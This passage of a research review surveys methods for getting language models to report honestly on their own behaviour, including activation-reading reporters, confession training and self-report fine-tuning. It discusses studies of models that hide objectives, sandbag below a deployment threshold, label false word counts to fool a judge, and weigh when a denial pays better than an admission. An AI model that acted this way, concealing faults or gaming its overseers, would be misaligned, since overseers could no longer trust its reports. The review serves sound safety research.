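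The masked versions are the most useful for working out where the reporter's information comes from. Without masking, the model processes the whole conversation again with the adapter on, so its activations for the answer differ from those it had when writing it. Masking keeps the adapter off until the review begins, which preserves the original activations exactly. Masking lowered average accuracy by 11 points with one set of training data and 9 with the other, whereas it should have raised accuracy if the reporter mainly read the model's internal state from when it wrote the answer.

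The drop suggests that much of the unmasked reporter's accuracy comes from rereading the conversation with weights trained to find faults. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the adapter may learn to amplify signs of misbehaviour, which the review then picks up. Either way, the review relies on processing that did not happen when the model answered. The evidence is limited because the researchers trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four review instructions. One masked version caught as many biased answers as any other version and lost accuracy only by failing clean ones, so a stricter threshold for failing an answer might recover some of the lost accuracy.

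Even the masked reporters beat the ordinary Llama by 13 to 15 points. This advantage may come more from the model's weights than from its activations. The deceptive model learned the list of biases in training, and anyone who knows the list can spot one of them, such as a population in brackets, without access to the model's internal state. The ordinary Llama had neither the list nor any training in reviewing. A fair control would give it both, along with the transcript, but Dietz and colleagues do not report one.

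With the adapter, the model could also describe some of the hidden biases it had learned in an otherwise empty conversation, such as asking for tips when it writes in German. A reporter that only reads transcripts could not do this, because it would have no answer to review. But these reports concern lasting habits, so they do not show that the reporter can identify the belief behind a particular answer.

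To estimate how much the reporter relies on surface cues, the researchers mismatched system prompts and answers. This lowered accuracy by 9.2 points for a Gemma model trained to review its own answers, and by 4.5 points for one trained to review answers from Qwen, which could not involve any memory of Gemma's reasoning. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to knowledge of the model's own reasoning and call the estimate approximate. The subtraction assumes that both reporters rely equally on surface cues, which the experiment does not test.

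In a separate test on Qwen3-14B, the adapter scored 90.6% on kinds of fault absent from training, compared with 81.0% for linear probes. It did badly on fabricated statistics unless its training included them, perhaps because the model's internal state does not always indicate that a number is made up. The conversation could also mislead the reporter. With a general review instruction, an automated attacker needed about four attempts on average to make it pass a harmful answer.

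### A test for a direct translator

A direct translator would give the correct answer when the model knows the truth but the text suggests a different answer and human labellers would be wrong. The cup game could test this. Suppose developers train an agent on games in which a blue mark on the table means that someone has moved the cylinder one cup to the right. In the transcript, the cylinder goes under cup 2 and the table has a blue mark. The agent has learned the rule, so it knows the cylinder is under cup 3.

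The developers train the reporter only on games without the mark, where people label every case correctly. On the marked game, a direct translator answers "cup 3" and a human simulator answers "cup 2". The reporter has to start from a model that never learned the rule, or it could itself apply the rule to the text. The control is a second reader that gets the same training but sees only the transcript. The game should also reward the agent for naming an empty cup, so that a reporter cannot succeed by reading the agent's planned answer.

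None of the studies above combines these conditions. In Taboo, the text omits the secret but does not point to a wrong one. In Split Personality Training, the text misleads the ordinary Llama, which passes more than half of the biased answers, but the reporter shares the weights that contain the biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the same problem when they audited a model with the same kind of hidden objective. Agents using their autoencoder found the root cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data, but the autoencoder had started from the model's weights.

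A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. When the UK AI Security Institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Without prompting, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. In 10 of 16 evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoder's descriptions referred to evaluation for more than 5% of transcripts. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being evaluated. The researchers saw more of these references when they steered the model towards thinking it was in a test, but they could not check any individual case.

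In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created a label for each case by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer when it believed it was being evaluated, and to leave that belief out of its reasoning. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the symbol appeared in less than 1% of answers on every dataset. The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations, using reporters built on the original Qwen model, which had never learned what the symbol meant.

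The measure was AUC, the probability that a reporter gives a higher score to a random case with the symbol than to a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. At the best position in the text, the best Activation Oracle setting had a median AUC of 0.63 across four datasets. The same model without oracle training reached 0.58. The best linear probe reached 0.66, and a method that converts activations into likely output words reached 0.72. No method was reliable across all four datasets.

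This was a fairly easy test, because the model mostly responded to obvious features of exam questions. In one dataset, the first word of the prompt predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.97. The text therefore often suggested the right answer, whereas the full test for a direct translator requires text that suggests the wrong one. Some failures may have had other causes, since the model might have recognized the test only after the point where the researchers read its activations.

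## Rewarding honest reports after the action

Developers can ask a model what it did after it finishes a task and reward it for answering honestly, instead of training a separate adapter to report on it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method of this kind and its first tests on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After its main answer, the model writes a second output, called a confession. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits in it changes the reward for the main answer.

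### How the scoring removes the reason to conceal

After the model answers the user, a system message asks it for a report on that answer. The model lists every explicit or implicit instruction the answer should have followed, analyses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. The reward model doesn't need a record of what the model really did, so developers can add these reports to ordinary training tasks.

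Suppose the rules of the cup game require the agent to lift every cup it hasn't ruled out before it answers. The agent lifts cups 1 and 3, answers "cup 4", falsely claims to have checked cup 2, and earns 1 point. If admitting this could cancel the point, the agent would do better to keep lying. In OpenAI's design, the agent keeps the point and can earn a further reward for an honest report. It no longer needs to hide the guess to protect its point, but it has no new reason to stop guessing. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour rather than prevent it.

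### Separate rewards, shared weights

Unlike a belief line, a report written after the action cannot influence that action. The report's reward also trains only the report, so it doesn't directly reinforce what the model did beforehand. It can still affect later actions, because the same weights produce both actions and reports. A model that learns to admit guesses might guess less, or only its reports might change. Training on the task could also affect the reports. If a model learns to put false claims in its answers because they fool the task grader, it might make false claims in its reports too.

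Even when the same weights produce the answer and the report, the report may not draw on whatever produced the answer. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a model has access to the activations from its original work while it confesses, including any reasoning it never wrote down. But it could also work from the transcript alone, as a separately trained reporter could. One way to test this is to compare a model's reports on its own transcripts with its reports on another model's, which Barak and colleagues had not yet done.

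### Is honesty the easiest way to score?

The judge that scores the reports can make mistakes, just as the task grader can, so a model might learn to trick both. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the "path of least resistance". In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking its grader, so cheating gets more reward. Even if a false denial in its report would then trick the judge half the time, the model gets more reward by admitting the cheat, as long as the judge verifies honest admissions more than half the time.

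They give two reasons to expect this. A model that cheated on purpose can show how it did so, even if the task itself was too hard for it. And a judge can more easily check one fault the model points out than search an answer for every possible fault.

Let h be the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission, and d the chance that it accepts a false denial. If an accepted report earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, honesty earns more on average when h > d. The argument fails when h < d, which can happen when a fault is hard to notice and hard to explain, as with the flawless screen in the vault. Suppose the judge would notice a subtle piece of tampering only 1 time in 100, but would misunderstand and reject an honest explanation of it 1 time in 10. A denial then earns 0.99 on average and an admission 0.9.

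An extra penalty for denials that the judge catches would help. With a penalty of k, the expected reward for a denial is 0.99 − 0.01k, so an honest report has the higher expected reward once k exceeds 9. If the judge never catches the denial, no penalty is large enough. The model could also admit a small fault and omit the serious one, and a judge that overlooks the serious fault would rate the report as complete.

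Whether honesty is the best strategy also depends on how well the model can predict the judge. Suppose an admission earns a reward of 0.9, a successful denial earns 1, and a failed denial earns 0. Half of the model's cheats are blatant, with denials that fool the judge 20% of the time, and half are subtle, with denials that fool it 99% of the time. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart expects about 0.6 from a denial, so it should admit everything. If it learns to tell them apart, it should admit only the blatant ones. Honesty could therefore stop being the best strategy as models get better at predicting which denials will succeed.

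### A judge that could not count

OpenAI tested the argument by using the same weak model to judge both answers and reports. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. In one task, the user asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model ended its first sentence with "(12)", although the sentence has 11 words in the published English translation.

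Labels like this often fooled the task judge. It detected fewer of the model's failures as training went on, but the share of failures that the model admitted in its reports rose to nearly 100%. In its report on the chef's letter, the model wrote that it had labelled the sentences but that the first did not appear to have 12 words.

A model could reach 100% by admitting failure every time, but Barak and colleagues found that reports were also highly accurate when answers met the limits. The result fits their argument, because even a poor counter can check a sentence once someone points to it. This also makes the test a favourable one, and a harder test would use faults that the judge cannot confirm even after the model describes them. The experiment had no control run with the same task training but no reward for reports, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from that reward.

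### Reports before and after training

Across its tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI found that the model failed to comply and then did not admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so the share of failures that went unreported depends on how often the model failed. It would be 8.8% if the model failed half the time and 44% if it failed a tenth of the time.

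Barak and colleagues later compared the model's reports before and after training with an improved version of the method. A separate judge received a definition of the bad behaviour in each test and sorted the reports into five categories. In the clearest admissions, the model named an objective it had failed because of the behaviour. In the other four categories, it mentioned the behaviour elsewhere in the report, was unsure whether it had happened, left it out or denied it.

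Training made little difference to the reports when the model had behaved well, since most of those were already correct. When it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to name an objective it had failed to meet and less likely to express uncertainty. This improvement varied between tests, and on one the reports seemed to get worse.

That test was for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, fewer of its reports counted as clear admissions. Barak and colleagues read the apparent failures and found that most were borderline, because the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain that it did so to stay below the threshold.

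These reports describe the action correctly but omit the belief that led to it. A reader would know not to trust the score but might blame ordinary mistakes. To check the motive without relying on the report, researchers could remove the warning about deployment and see whether the score rises.

The model was also more likely to leave a failure out of its report when it had been confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose. OpenAI describes most such errors as benign, and they are to be expected from training that rewards honesty. But they limit what an overseer can learn. For example, the agent that mistook an orange cylinder for a yellow one would sincerely report that its answer followed from the evidence.

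In a preliminary comparison, Barak and colleagues gave a monitor the model's report instead of, or along with, its written reasoning. Many of the tests asked whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. The monitor often did worse with the report than with the reasoning, although the report helped in some tests. A report follows a fixed structure, so it can miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. But a report doesn't require written reasoning, and OpenAI found that confessions still worked when the model had answered without any.

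### Self-report fine-tuning

Confession training adds a reward for honest reports to tasks the model is already learning. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) used a much smaller dataset to train GPT-4.1 to make mistakes and then admit them. They collected 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and used each question twice to make 770 short conversations. In each conversation, the assistant gives one of the answers, the user asks whether it was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The model learns to imitate both of the assistant's turns, so it also learns to give the wrong answers.

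Li and colleagues then tested whether this would make the model reveal a hidden objective. They used tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns and gave the model such an objective in the system prompt, with instructions to keep it secret. In one task, the model had to organize a day trip while secretly sending the user's location to an outside email address. They then asked the model whether it had hidden goals. They scored its answers with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admits with the share of its admissions that are true, and has a maximum of 1.

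The average F1 rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none before training. In three of the four tasks, the model revealed just as much when the researchers also gave it an innocent cover story.

The training changed the model's reports, but the model still achieved its hidden objectives and evaded a monitor about as often as before. It also admitted objectives that it had failed to achieve, so its reports reflected what the prompt told it to do. The model didn't need access to its internal state to make these reports, because the objective was written in its input. When the trained model reported on transcripts from the original GPT-4.1 instead of its own, it detected hidden objectives slightly less often and recovered noticeably less detail.

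Some of the effect may come from disobedience. When system and user instructions conflicted, the trained model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, compared with 72% before training. A model that follows its system prompt less often will also be less likely to keep the prompt's secrets, though Li and colleagues doubt this is the main explanation.

### Which mistakes to train on

Li and colleagues varied the training data to find out why training a model to admit mistakes about school subjects also makes it reveal a secret objective. When they trained the model only on the admissions and supplied the wrong answers as context, it detected far fewer hidden objectives in two tasks and revealed no details in any task. When they trained it only to give some wrong answers, its accuracy at judging whether its answers were true fell from 99% to 72% (chance is 50%). The full method may therefore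 work by making the model less honest and then correcting it.

They also used difficult questions to which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. When they trained it to call that answer false, which was accurate but contradicted what it apparently believed, most of the effect on hidden objectives disappeared. When they instead trained it to call the answer true, much of the effect returned. Training for honesty and training for accuracy can therefore have different results when a model is mistaken.

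Teaching a model to give wrong answers is a drawback if people want to use it afterwards. Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026) tried to avoid this by using mistakes that GPT-4.1 already makes. They sampled ten answers to each question in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and kept the questions that the model answered correctly 40–80% of the time. They then made two training sets from these questions, one with the model's own wrong answers and one with wrong options it had never chosen.

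| | Model's own mistakes | Wrong answers it never gave |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty score under pressure to conceal | 5 | 48 |
| Errors on questions the original model got right | 11% | 48% |
| Rejects wrong answers it never gives | 89% | 89% |
| Rejects its own wrong answers | 47% | 27% |

To compute the honesty score, Chaurasia and colleagues inserted a right or wrong answer as the model's own reply and told it to defend that answer and conceal any mistake. The score is the percentage of wrong answers it admitted were wrong minus the percentage of right answers it falsely called wrong. Training on the model's own mistakes left this score at the original model's level. In two of the hidden-objective tasks, it also worked much less well than training on the other wrong answers, which brought detection close to its maximum.

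The new method preserved the model's factual accuracy. (Chaurasia and colleagues give the original model's error rate on the same questions as 9% in one place and essentially zero in another.) But the method lost most of the honesty that the training was meant to produce.

One explanation is that the model believes its own mistakes, so training it to disown them does not teach it to report what it believes. Li and colleagues' experiment with difficult questions also suggests this. Chaurasia and colleagues tested the explanation by comparing mistakes that the model made 13% of the time on average with mistakes that it made 65% of the time. Training on either set worked about equally poorly for detecting hidden objectives.

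The model rejected other wrong answers just as often as the comparison model did (third row of the table), which rules out the possibility that it had learned only to reject its own. The cause is still unknown. An answer that the model gives 13% of the time may still seem plausible to it, whereas it had never chosen the supplied answers in ten attempts. The study can't separate the effect of knowing that an answer is false from the effect of its source. It also used a single model, mostly with one training run per version.

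### Confessing to something that did not happen

A higher confession rate is an improvement only if the confessions are true. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to obey base64 instructions hidden in the user's prompt and to deny doing so. On 176 prompts with a hidden instruction, the model followed it 81% of the time and confessed 0.6% of the time. After self-report fine-tuning, it confessed 58.5% of the time but followed the instruction only 8% of the time, so most of its confessions were false.

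These percentages mean that the model confessed 103 times and obeyed the hidden instruction on 14 prompts, so at least 89 of the confessions came after it ignored the instruction. It also confessed on 27.7% of prompts that contained no hidden instruction. Many of the confessions repeated phrases from training, such as "my last answer was not the truth".

Training on only 500 examples of ordinary instruction data reduced the model's obedience to hidden instructions as much as the honesty training did, so the loss was not specific to honesty training. The behaviour was evidently so fragile that almost any further training could erase it. Researchers therefore need to check that it survives, and to count only the confessions that accompany it.

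### Correcting dishonesty or creating an honest channel

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, distinguishes two hopes for training of this kind. It might correct dishonesty by teaching a model that would have lied to tell the truth. Or it might create an honest-only channel, a marked part of the output where the model tells the truth even if it would lie about the same fact in its main answer. The second hope depends on training never rewarding dishonesty in that channel, and on the channel sharing the model's knowledge but not its tendency to deceive.

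Some evidence supports the first. Li and colleagues got strong results only when the training data gave the model some dishonesty to correct. Anthropic's *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (2025) found that training on honest follow-up answers raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five tests. But one test used models like those Basani and colleagues studied, and the Anthropic researchers did not report whether the models in that test still followed their hidden instructions after training, so some of the gain may not be genuine.

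In the same Anthropic study, researchers tried to create an honest channel with special tags. In one version, they trained the model to lie in its ordinary answers and tell the truth about the same questions inside the tags. None of the versions did better than training the model to be honest in general and adding the tags only when asking it a question.

OpenAI's weak-judge experiment is more encouraging for an honest channel, because the model's answers became more misleading while its reports became more honest. Still, the model might have admitted the miscounts just as readily if a user had asked. In OpenAI's other tests, the reports may have improved through more thorough checking rather than greater honesty, since the researchers found no deliberate omissions in the reports from before confession training.

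Three experiments would help to separate Marks's two explanations:

| Experiment after training | If training corrected dishonesty | If it created an honest channel |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the report as an ordinary follow-up question | About as honest as in the special format | Less honest than in the special format |
| Give the model a reason to lie in its main answer | The main answer is more honest than before | The main answer is as dishonest as before |
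| Train the model to lie about a new fact in its main answers | The report tends to repeat the lie | The report stays honest |

The experiments should start with a model that lies in its reports before training, since otherwise neither mechanism has any dishonesty to remove. They should also test on kinds of lie that are absent from training. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies generated by open-source models. On new kinds of lie, these detectors barely outperformed models that were only prompted, and larger prompted models often did better.

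It is also hard to establish that a model is lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, found that many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. A model that has come to believe its trained falsehood would repeat it even when reporting honestly. To avoid this problem, Cooney and colleagues built 13 models that reason in writing and used that reasoning to verify what each one believed.
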